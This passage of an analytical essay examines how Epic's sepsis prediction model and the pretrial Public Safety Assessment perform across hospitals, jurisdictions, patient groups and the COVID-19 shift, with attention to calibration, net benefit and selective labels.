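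Thresholds can differ between hospitals even when the scores are well calibrated. If septic patients at Michigan look much like its other patients, a well-calibrated model will give many of them low scores. The PPVs are stronger evidence of miscalibration. In Oregon, 26% of patients who reached a score of 29 had sepsis, compared with only 20% of those who reached 35 at MetroHealth. Unless risk fell as scores rose in Oregon, the same score meant a lower risk at MetroHealth. This is even though Oregon's patients had more chances to reach the threshold by accident, with a median of 83 scores per stay compared with 11. All four systems had already tuned the model to their own patients, so local tuning evidently did not give the scores a common meaning.

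Some patients became septic before the model could give them a usable score. Epic advises against relying on version 2 in the first hour of a visit unless complete blood count results are available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that hour without those results. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may well have recognised many of these patients without the score, since they were already very ill.

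The differences in AUROC fit the pattern Lyons and colleagues found. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where more patients developed sepsis during a long, complicated stay.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing within one organisation. They tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States, without showing staff the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by patients who then went home, and those patients are fairly easy to tell apart from septic ones. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for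 its wards.

### One score per stay or one every 15 minutes

Because every site in the four-system study had tuned the model, its results do not show how version 2 performs as delivered. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. (At the four health systems above, 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% everywhere else.)

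They measured the model's accuracy in two ways. The usual method uses one score per hospitalisation. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

Doctors, however, see scores as they arrive and don't know when sepsis will begin. So the researchers also went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals often do to spare staff, an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one, and the AUROC was 0.53.

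Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the model's accuracy. It ignores false alarms earlier in a septic patient's stay, and patients without sepsis have little time to trigger any, because half of them left within about five hours. But 0.62 isn't definitive either. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours. Local tuning may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the Tufts team calculated the AUROC separately for each hour and then averaged the results. At Tufts, both alerts and sepsis were most common soon after arrival, so giving higher scores early on raises the AUROC when all hours are pooled. The hourly method measures only how well the model picks out the right patients among those who have been in hospital equally long, and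 the untuned model did this poorly.

### Age, sex and race

Wong and colleagues checked version 2 for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Sepsis was more common among older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients, and the model's performance closely followed these base rates. Beyond that, they found no major deviation suggesting that it performed better or worse for any group.

This is reassuring about ranking, but the audit compared sepsis rates, typical scores and AUROCs, not calibration. Its definition of sepsis also left out untreated patients, so it could not show whether doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audit methods on synthetic patients, adds that auditors can miss a difference if they examine the wrong features or if a group is too small to reveal it.

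The Mass General Brigham results are similar. The AUROC was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men, and it ranged from 0.88 for White patients to 0.92 for Black patients, who had sepsis less often. Dutta and colleagues did publish calibration results, but only for the whole population. The expected calibration error was 0.05, or five percentage points, in a population where 2.9% had sepsis. A model that gave every patient a 2.9% risk would have had an error of zero but couldn't have distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it. The researchers call version 2's calibration relatively poor and warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

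Calibration also depends on what counts as sepsis. Only 1.2% of the same encounters involved sepsis under the definition behind a federal quality measure, so no set of scores can match both rates.

The Tufts study gives the most useful figures by group, because it reports sensitivity and PPV at a single threshold. Differences by race were modest, with PPVs between 13% and 17%, and differences by age were larger.

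| Age | Sepsis rate | Sensitivity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 14% | 0.75 |

The model missed about 35 of the 54 sepsis cases among the youngest patients. Yet its alerts were more often correct for young patients than for old ones, even though sepsis was ten times as common among the old. One explanation is that a score of 25 meant a higher risk for a 25-year-old than for an 80-year-old, which would be a failure of subgroup calibration. This is only weak evidence, because the PPV for young patients rests on about 19 correct alerts, and the scores above 25 may have been distributed differently in the two groups.

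Of the studies of version 1, the one by Ostermayer and colleagues at two county emergency departments in Houston comes closest to addressing race. Hispanic patients accounted for 55% of the encounters and Black patients for 30%, probably a very different mix from the one in Epic's training data. The alert caught only 15% of sepsis cases in the six hours before they began. The researchers write that racial differences "most likely contribute" to the alert's unusual performance there. But they did not report its accuracy for any racial group, and sepsis rates did not differ significantly by race in their data, so the study does not show that race was the reason the alert did badly.

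Researchers have documented poor calibration overall, less accurate risk ranking among sicker patients, and scores that mean different things at different hospitals. Published figures on subgroup calibration are scarce for deployed sepsis models, and none of these studies provides any by age, sex or race, so the evidence doesn't establish that Epic's model was miscalibrated for large patient groups.

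The missing analysis is not especially difficult. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes one for a model already in use in a large health system, with separate calibration results by race, gender, hospital and insurance type. Such analyses may be rare partly because reporting standards require too little. According to *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, the TRIPOD guidelines for prediction studies strongly recommend testing a model on other places, periods and populations, but do not specify what an adequate test would be.

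### Searching for groups nobody named

An audit by age, sex and race can find only errors that vary with those traits. The score might instead misjudge women over 70 with kidney disease, or patients whose race nobody recorded. Auditors can't check every combination of traits, because the groups quickly become too small and too numerous.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, ask a narrower question: does any badly calibrated group exist? They define strong calibration as calibration for every possible subgroup, and allow a tolerance δ, such as five percentage points. To test whether a model underestimates anyone's risk by more than δ:

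1. Divide the patients into two sets. In one set, subtract each patient's predicted risk from the actual outcome (1 or 0). The difference is the residual.
2. Train several new models to predict these residuals from the patients' characteristics. They are learning where the original model goes wrong.
3. Use them to sort the patients in the other set, starting with those whose risk the original model seems to have underestimated most.
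4. Go down the list and keep a running total of how far the actual outcomes exceed the predicted risks plus δ, giving more weight to patients with larger predicted residuals.

If a misjudged group exists and the new models have found it, the total climbs steadily while the list runs through that group, then levels off or falls. The test uses the highest point:

T = max over c of (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ − δ) · gᵢ, summed over patients with gᵢ > c

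Here p̂ᵢ is the original prediction for patient i, gᵢ is the predicted residual and c is where the sum stops. The test uses the largest T that any of the new models produces.

Some peak will appear by luck alone. To see how high such a peak could be, the researchers simulate outcomes many times as if every patient's true risk were p̂ᵢ + δ, where δ is the largest error they are willing to tolerate. If the real peak is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, they conclude that the model underestimates some patients' risk by more than δ.

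In the example of groups A and B, a tolerance of two points would allow for 60 cases in group A, but 75 occurred. If the new models learned to distinguish the groups, the total would rise across group A's 500 patients and peak there, even though nobody had told the auditors that the groups existed.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts unplanned readmissions to Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. They used the version of the test that checks for overestimated risk, and it detected some. The running total rose briefly and then fell, which suggests that the error affected a small group. Apart from the predicted risk itself, the most useful variable for locating that group was a patient's number of contacts with the hospital, which the researchers consider a good proxy for medical and social need. An audit limited to race and sex could easily have missed the error.

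The test gives a yes or no answer and only clues about who is affected. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) presents a newer method that splits patients into a tree of subgroups according to how far predictions differ from outcomes, so that each branch describes a group in terms a doctor can understand. Both methods compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so neither can find a group in which doctors fail to diagnose sepsis. Feng and colleagues did not test a sepsis alert, but hospitals that use Epic's model already store the scores and patient records needed to test one.

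### When a group would be better off without the score

Finding a badly calibrated group does not show that the score harms it, since a wrong score can still fall on the right side of the alert threshold. Net benefit measures whether the error matters:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts among n patients, and p is the risk at which acting on an alert becomes worthwhile. If p is 8%, one true alert offsets 11.5 false ones. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Rothblum and Yona call a model clinically harmful if, at some threshold, it does worse than the better of treating everyone and treating no one.

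Suppose the hospital with groups A and B sets its alert threshold at 8%. Every patient scores 10%, so every patient triggers an alert.

| | Net benefit at a threshold of 8% |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.087 = 0.022 |
| Group A | 0.15 − 0.85 × 0.087 = 0.076 |
| Group B | 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.087 = −0.033 |

The score appears to help the hospital's patients overall, but group B would be better off without it. The 475 false alerts in group B do as much harm as 41 true alerts would do good, and the group has only 25 true alerts. If the hospital raised the threshold to 12%, nobody would trigger an alert, and group A would be harmed instead, because treating everyone in group A would have a net benefit of 0.034, while relying on the score would have a net benefit of zero.

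In real hospitals, doctors look for sepsis with or without a score, so comparing the score with their unaided judgement is fairer than comparing it with treating everyone or no one. None of the version 2 studies compared the score with doctors' unaided judgement for separate groups of patients.

Rothblum and Yona also consider what to do when some miscalibration is unavoidable but its direction is unknown. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the treatment threshold p is 5%, so a patient with a predicted risk of 4% should not be treated if the score is right. But the true risk might be 6%, in which case withholding treatment would be the worse choice. They calculate the threshold that limits the worst possible loss, which in a case like this is lower than 5%. A lower threshold would protect group A but cause more false alarms in group B. Recalibrating the scores for each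 group would avoid that trade-off, but someone would first have to identify the groups.

In the Tufts figures, the alerts produced 5.9 false alarms for every true one across all patients, but 6.3 among patients over 69 and 3.4 among those under 34. If a hospital would accept six false alarms for each true alert, the model would have a slightly positive net benefit overall but a slightly negative one for the oldest patients, who have the most sepsis. If the hospital would accept nine, the model would be better than no alerts and no treatment for all three age groups.

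## Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 changed the hospital

Data from the spring of 2020 make distribution shift easier to isolate than comparing hospitals does, because hospitals differ in their patients, habits and definitions of sepsis all at once. Within a few weeks, COVID-19 changed which patients were in hospitals that already used version 1 of Epic's model, while the model stayed the same.

### More alerts from fewer patients

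*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri from November 2019 to April 2020. It counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, up to one per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals' figures by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged |
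|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients flagged more than doubled. That share generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones.

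Judging by the weekly figures, the change came in two stages. Hospitals cancelled elective surgery, and in the first two weeks the number of patients fell by 30% while alerts rose by only 13%. Over the next three weeks the number of patients barely changed, but alerts rose by another 44%.

Emptier wards explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before, equal to 14% of patients. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from new kinds of patients or from higher scores.

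### How Michigan came to pause the alerts

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported sepsis alerts at levels that "felt untenable", Karandeep Singh told Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. By that stage of the outbreak, the share of patients flagged across the 24 hospitals had doubled.

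The published accounts disagree about what went wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2021 letter by Singh and others, says that the alerts were spurious and that dataset shift had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". Four months later, Wong, Singh and colleagues offered dataset shift only as a possible explanation. They had not measured the model's accuracy, and they noted that even accurate alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed hospital. The July letter also says that the hospital's AI committee decommissioned the model, but "paused" is more accurate, since Michigan later went back to version 1.

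### What COVID-19 did to the score

*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) lists temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count among the model's inputs. COVID-19 can cause fever, fast breathing and abnormal blood tests, so a severe case can give the model inputs similar to those from bacterial sepsis.

Doctors' reactions to the new disease probably raised scores further, because antibiotic orders inflate version 1's score, though Schertz and colleagues say the amount is unknown. The *SHEA statement on antibiotic stewardship in hospitals during public health emergencies* cites studies in which 60% to 100% of COVID-19 patients received antibiotics on admission or soon after, although only an estimated 3.1% to 5.5% arrived with a bacterial infection as well. It also cites a later study in which 56.5%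 received antibiotics. Even with the lowest of these treatment rates and the highest infection rate, at most about one in ten treated patients had a bacterial infection, so an antibiotic order had become much weaker evidence of one.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn in a supplement to their letter that if a hospital adds a laboratory test to a standard set of orders, routine use of that set may also inflate risk scores. Neither the letter nor the alert study identifies which inputs drove the increase in 2020.

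All three kinds of shift may have been present. The covariate shift is the clearest, because fewer patients were recovering from planned operations and more had fevers and breathing trouble. On its own, this would produce more alerts without making the scores less accurate.

Whether there was also a label shift depends on whether sepsis caused by the virus counts. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined 29,615 admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals between March and May 2020. They classified 2,204 (7.4%) as presumed bacterial sepsis and another 1,469 (5.0%) as sepsis caused by COVID-19. The base rate was therefore 12.4% with both included. The 7.4% for bacterial sepsis alone was close to the 7.1% average for the whole study, which ran until November 2022 but had no figures from before the pandemic. Even with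 both included, this was not a pure label shift, because patients with viral sepsis differed from those with bacterial sepsis. Over the whole study, only 3% of patients with viral sepsis had a positive blood culture in their first two days, compared with about 15% of those with presumed bacterial sepsis.

The definition matters even more for concept shift. Suppose that before the pandemic, 12 of every 100 patients with a certain set of vital signs had bacterial sepsis. Then 100 COVID-19 patients with the same vital signs arrive, of whom 5 have bacterial sepsis and another 28 have viral sepsis, roughly in line with the studies above. The risk of bacterial sepsis at those vital signs falls from 12% to 8.5% (17 of 200), while the risk of any sepsis rises to 22.5% (45 of 200). A score that had been correct would now overestimate the risk of bacterial sepsis and underestimate the risk of sepsis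 overall.

Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning*, expect concept shift in sepsis to come from changes to its official definition, which hospitals would know about. They say a pandemic can suddenly change the inputs and the base rate. This view of concept shift seems too narrow, because a fever can become weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis without anyone redefining sepsis. But the pandemic did make the definition of sepsis a practical problem. The CDC's criteria require a blood culture and several days of antibiotics, so Schertz and colleagues had to write a separate definition for COVID-19, which accounted for 339 of the 1,663 sepsis admissions they studied at five North Carolina hospitals.

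### Whether the extra alerts were correct

A model that predicts serious illness should give more alerts when patients are sicker. Wong and colleagues note that in the first wave, more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

The Massachusetts figures suggest there were enough septic patients to explain much of the increase. Patients with viral sepsis made up 5% of admissions, but over the whole study their median stay was 10 days, compared with 3 for patients without sepsis. Longer stays matter because a patient could trigger an alert every day. If those medians are close to the averages, patients with viral sepsis occupied about 13% of beds, while the share of patients flagged at the 24 hospitals rose by about 11 percentage points. This rough comparison doesn't show that the model flagged these patients.

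There is also some evidence that the model ranked patients as well as before. Kamran and colleagues cite a nine-hospital study by Lyons and colleagues, which found that the model performed similarly for patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. But this evidence is inconclusive, because a measure of ranking would not reveal scores that were too high for every COVID-19 patient.

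Even a correct alert may have been little help, because hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and staff treating severe COVID-19 already knew their patients were in danger. Michigan therefore had a good reason to pause the alerts whether or not they had become less accurate.

The pause could also have harmed patients, because people were still developing bacterial sepsis. In the Massachusetts hospitals it was more common than viral sepsis even during the first wave. The harm at Michigan was probably small, because the model had added little there before doctors began treatment. None of these studies measured whether the extra alerts or the pause harmed any patients.

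To find out whether the model became less accurate, researchers would need to compare patients with the same score before and after the first COVID-19 case. The share with sepsis at each score would stay the same if only the mix of patients had changed, but a fall in that share would mean that the same alert had become weaker evidence of sepsis. Researchers would also have to count bacterial and viral sepsis separately, since the risk of one can fall while the other rises, and use scores from before treatment began.

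They would also need doctors to read at least a sample of the records. The CDC's criteria count courses of antibiotics, which many COVID-19 patients received without having a bacterial infection, so applying the criteria automatically could misclassify viral sepsis as bacterial. Shappell and colleagues had doctors review the records of 200 COVID-19 hospitalisations and found sepsis caused by the virus in 64. The five hospitals in their study belong to Mass General Brigham, which also supplied scores for the alert study, so Mass General Brigham may already have most of the data needed for this comparison.

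### Models that held up

Other models got through the pandemic with less trouble. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers, some of whom worked for the software company Dedalus, trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital on records from before the test years. These were the results for sepsis:

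| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nürtingen: AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Nürtingen: sepsis rate | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Nürtingen: patients flagged | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Bad Oeynhausen: AUROC | – | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Bad Oeynhausen: sepsis rate | – | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Bad Oeynhausen: patients flagged | – | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

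None of the six models had a statistically significant change in AUROC from year to year, but calibration was less stable. At Nürtingen, predictions from the sepsis and delirium models drifted away from the observed frequencies at higher predicted risks, and those from the sepsis model at Bad Oeynhausen did so slightly. The kidney injury models stayed calibrated at both hospitals. The researchers suspect this is because they identified kidney injury from laboratory criteria, but delirium and sepsis from discharge codes, which change with coding policy.

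Alert rates for delirium, kidney injury and sepsis were steady at Bad Oeynhausen but rose at Nürtingen, from 10.8% to 15.4% for delirium and from 22.4% to 26.6% for kidney injury. The sepsis alerts at Nürtingen must have become less reliable or already been unreliable. In 2018, there were 1.67 sepsis cases for every 11.86 alerts, so at most 14% of flagged patients could have had sepsis, even if the model had caught every case. By 2021, that maximum was below 10%. The researchers nevertheless found no significant change in net benefit at the thresholds they considered relevant.

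The increase at Nürtingen began before COVID-19, and the researchers think it probably happened because patients' records contained more and more observations. Comparing only 2019 with 2021 would have made the increase look like an effect of the pandemic. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, which studies a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration, avoids this mistake by measuring slow changes before the pandemic separately from sudden changes during it.

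The German results don't rule out a brief surge like the American one. If sepsis alerts had doubled for six weeks, the year's average would have risen by only about 12%, roughly as much as it was already rising each year at Nürtingen. The researchers also applied the models to old records and scored patients at the end of their stay, when the most information was available. But unlike Epic's version 1, the models excluded inputs that typically appear only after a doctor suspects the condition, which may have helped.

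A tool that predicts blood culture results also maintained its performance. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports an AUROC of 0.78 between October 2021 and September 2022, within the range of its original tests, although 328 of the patients had COVID-19 and the tool's training data included no such patients. The tool predicted a laboratory result, whose meaning had not changed. However, the test took place well after the first wave, when hospitals had more experience with the disease.

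A stable AUROC can be misleading when the outcome is rare. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict death after surgery, which happens to about 1% of patients. During the first wave, the trade-off between sensitivity and PPV became drastically worse, while the AUROC of one type of model hardly changed.

Retraining can recover some lost accuracy. Rahmani and colleagues, who worked for the company Dascena, used records from four hospitals to simulate a major event such as the pandemic. A sepsis model they left unchanged finished with an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.868 for one they retrained. They suggest retraining every couple of months or after several thousand patients, but at Michigan the alerts had become unmanageable in less than one month.

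## Pretrial risk scores moved from one place to another

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail. About 90 people charged with felonies appear in Chicago's Central Bond Court each day, and a hearing often takes less than a minute, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. *Bond Court Observations* describes the judge reading the charges and asking a court officer to read out the defendant's risk scores. After hearing briefly from both sides, the judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, require electronic monitoring, set bail or order detention without bail.

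The scores come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, launched in 2012. Two researchers working for the foundation analysed about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions to find what predicted missed hearings and new arrests. Many older tools relied on records from a handful of places and often predicted poorly elsewhere. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2013) called the PSA "universal". By 2019, more than 40 jurisdictions used it, including all of Kentucky and New Jersey.

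### From nine facts to a score

The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record. It produces separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) counts a missed hearing if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, and defines new criminal activity as an arrest while on release, whether or not the person is guilty.

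*Validating the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) lists the points the PSA assigns to each fact about a defendant. Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for robbery while he has a shoplifting charge pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, for which he served a month in jail, and he missed one hearing last year.

| Fact | Missed hearing | New crime | Violence |
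|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Earlier jail sentence | – | 2 | – |
| Total points | 4 of 7 | 9 of 13 | 4 of 7 |
| Result | Score of 4 | Score of 6 | Flag |

With a single minor conviction, he gets a violence flag and the highest possible new-crime score. If he were a year older, his new-crime score would be 5.

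The points are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction decides what to recommend for each score. Cook County, which includes Chicago, recommended detention for people with the highest scores. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, this man's scores led to a recommendation of detention or release under maximum conditions until April 2023, when officials relabelled that category as the highest level of supervision. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) says the tool was never meant to recommend detention. Judges in Multnomah County, Oregon, use the scores only to decide how closely to monitor people they release.

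A score of 6 is not a probability. To know what it means, a judge needs to know how often people with that score are arrested again, and the rates in the PSA's training materials came from the developer's data. Those rates depend on local policing as well as defendants' behaviour, and slower courts leave people on release for longer, so a move to a new county can bring concept shift. (Reforms can have the same effect within one county over time, producing what critics call "zombie predictions".)

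### Cook County's results

The Appeal compared the developer's figures with Cook County's records from October 2017 to December 2018. In the development data, 55% of released people with the highest new-crime score were arrested again, while in Cook County 24% of those with that score faced new charges. Among people with a violence flag, about 1% faced a new violent charge, compared with 0.5% of those without one.

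The article gives conflicting figures for how often flagged people in the development data had a new violent arrest. One passage gives 7%, but another puts Cook County's rate at more than ten times lower than the rate in the training documents, which implies around 10%. Slides by Bersch (2016), published by North Carolina's courts, give 7.2% for people with a flag and 2.4% for everyone else. They also give 11.1% for the top group on a six-point violence scale. The "more than 10 times" claim probably compares Cook County's flagged defendants with that top group. The correct comparison is with the 7.2% for flagged people, which is about seven times Cook County's rate.

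Much of this difference probably comes from how the court defined violence. The Circuit Court of Cook County's dashboard (2019) counts only murder and non-negligent manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated battery as violent. The court's 2019 study found that 147 of 24,504 released defendants, or 0.6%, faced a new violent charge (Circuit Court of Cook County, *Chief Judge Evans releases bail reform report*). The Chicago Tribune also counted domestic violence, battery and simple assault, which raised the rate to 2.4% (Austin and Naro-Ware, 2020, *Why Bail Reform is Safe and Effective*). *Dollars and Sense in Cook County* (Stemen and Olson) counted every new case in which the most serious charge was an offence against a person, and got 3%. The average in the PSA's development data was 2.8%, so violent rearrests may have been about as common in Cook County as in the places that data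 came from.

None of these broader counts gives a separate rate for flagged defendants. If their rate rose in the same proportion as everyone else's, it would be 4% or 5%. Stemen and Olson included the flag in their statistical model and found no association with new violent cases after accounting for age, current charge and other factors. This is weak evidence against the flag, because the flag itself uses some of those factors and about a quarter of the defendants had no matching PSA record.

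The gap in new-crime rates is harder to explain. The development data counted arrests and Cook County counted charges, which may explain some of the gap because prosecutors don't charge everyone the police arrest. The court's short follow-up, an average of 154 days, probably explains little of it. Stemen and Olson followed people for up to a year and found that 17% had a new case, the same overall rate that Austin and Naro-Ware report from the court's study. People with the highest score were only seven percentage points above that average, which suggests that the score separated Cook County's released defendants less well than it had separated those in the developer's data.

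### Kentucky and New Jersey

The figures can vary a lot even within one state, as they did in Kentucky. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that 8.6% of flagged people in Kentucky had a new violent arrest, compared with 0.5% of others, making flagged people "17 times" as likely to have one. A later study by DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, also supported by the foundation, covered more than 160,000 people whom Kentucky released between July 2013 and December 2014. According to The Appeal, it found rates of 3% for flagged defendants and 1% for defendants overall.

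The two periods overlap, so geography can't explain the difference. The first figure came from a pilot with a select group of judges, and the two studies may also have counted violence differently. Kentucky's training materials still used the "17 times" figure in 2019, when The Appeal asked about it and a court spokesperson called it a mistake.

New Jersey reported a much higher rate. In 2018, 14% of the people it released from the highest risk category were arrested for a new violent offense. The Champion's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments* gives 11% for flagged people in New Jersey, citing a 2016 manual. But New Jersey's bail reform took effect in 2017, so that number may be the developer's 11.1% and not a local result.

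A spokesperson for New Jersey's courts said that different release rates might explain some of the variation. New Jersey released 96% of defendants before trial, Cook County 84% and Kentucky 69%. A state that releases nearly everyone also releases people whom judges elsewhere would hold, which would help explain New Jersey's high rate of violent charges among flagged defendants. It does not explain why that rate was lower in Cook County than in Kentucky, since Cook County released more of its defendants.

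### What a high score costs

In Cook County, judges released more than 97% of people in the lowest risk category. More than half of "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and about a third had no chance of bail. Most of those released had to pay at least $2,000 or accept electronic monitoring. *Protecting Pretrial Freedom* (2019), by the advocacy group Coalition to End Money Bond, reports that nearly half of the money bonds at Central Bond Court in the first half of 2019 were unaffordable.

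The Champion notes that people can lose their jobs, homes or custody of their children after just 48 hours in jail, and that detention makes a conviction and a harsher sentence more likely.

It is less certain how much of this harm the scores caused. Stemen and Olson found that people with higher scores were less likely to get out, even after accounting for their charges. But judges can see the criminal record behind a score and might have held many of the same people without the score. The PSA may also have helped other defendants. In the two months after Cook County fully adopted it, 67% of defendants in cases without violence or weapons got out without paying bail, up from 52% three months earlier.

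Distribution shift is only part of the problem. Even in the developer's data, only about 7% of flagged people had a new violent arrest, so calling them "high risk" was already misleading. To prevent one such arrest by detaining flagged defendants, a court would have had to hold about 14 people in that data, compared with about 100 in Cook County by the court's narrow count. The shift therefore makes detention look much harder to justify. Sandra Mayson, a law professor, argues that a risk too low to justify detaining someone who faces no charges should not justify pretrial detention either.

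### The people whose outcomes nobody saw

All of these rearrest rates have a selective labels problem, because they cover only people whom judges released. In Bernalillo County, for instance, Severson and Ferguson had to leave out 9,901 closed cases in which the defendant spent no time in the community.

A low rearrest rate can therefore mean that a score overstates risk, or that judges recognised the most dangerous people with that score and kept them in jail. Suppose 1,000 people in Cook County have the highest new-crime score, judges release half of them, and 120 of those released (24%) face new charges. For the rate among all 1,000 to be 55%, 430 of the 500 people kept in jail (86%) would have to face new charges if released. Judges are very unlikely to be able to pick out future offenders that well in hearings of about a minute.

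The 55% also came only from people judges had released. Selection can explain the gap only to the extent that Cook County's judges detained a riskier share of the top group than judges in the development data did. It therefore makes the size of the gap uncertain, but probably doesn't explain all of it.

They weaken the finding about violence much more. If 500 of 1,000 flagged people are released and 1% of them face a new violent charge, that is 5 people. For the rate among all 1,000 to reach 7.2%, 67 of the 500 in jail, or about 13%, would have had to face one if released. This is plausible, because judges tended to hold people accused of the worst crimes. In the 15 months after the county's 2017 bail reform, they denied bail in 92% of murder cases and 33% of cases involving Class X felonies, the most serious class below murder. Given this and the narrow definition of violence, Cook County's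 1% is weak evidence of how dangerous its flagged defendants were as a group.

Release conditions also complicate the comparison because people with high scores usually get more supervision, which might partly explain a low rearrest rate among them.

The Champion argues that leaving detained people out of the development data makes risk tools overpredict, because some of them would have succeeded on release. The tools would overpredict for this reason only if the detained people were safer than released people with the same score. That could happen where detention depends on money, but if judges detain the most dangerous people, leaving them out makes the tools underpredict.

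### Newer results from New Mexico and Oregon

Two recent studies are more favourable to the PSA's main scales. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) analysed 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts. Lovins and Magnuson studied 7,077 people in Multnomah County whose cases had closed between June 2023 and December 2025. The table shows how many people at each new-crime score had a new arrest. The New Mexico study also counted new charges, and the Multnomah County study counted only arrests that led to a jail booking.

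| New-crime score | Development data | New Mexico | Multnomah County |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 15% | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| 4 | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 5 | 48% | 34% | 30% |
| 6 | 55% | 40% | 32% |

The rate rises with every score in both places, so the scale still ranks people usefully. At the four lowest scores, the local rates are within about four percentage points of the developer's. The large gaps are at scores of 5 and 6, where Cook County's 24% is also well below the developer's figures. A judge who relied on those figures would overestimate risk most for the people most likely to be jailed.

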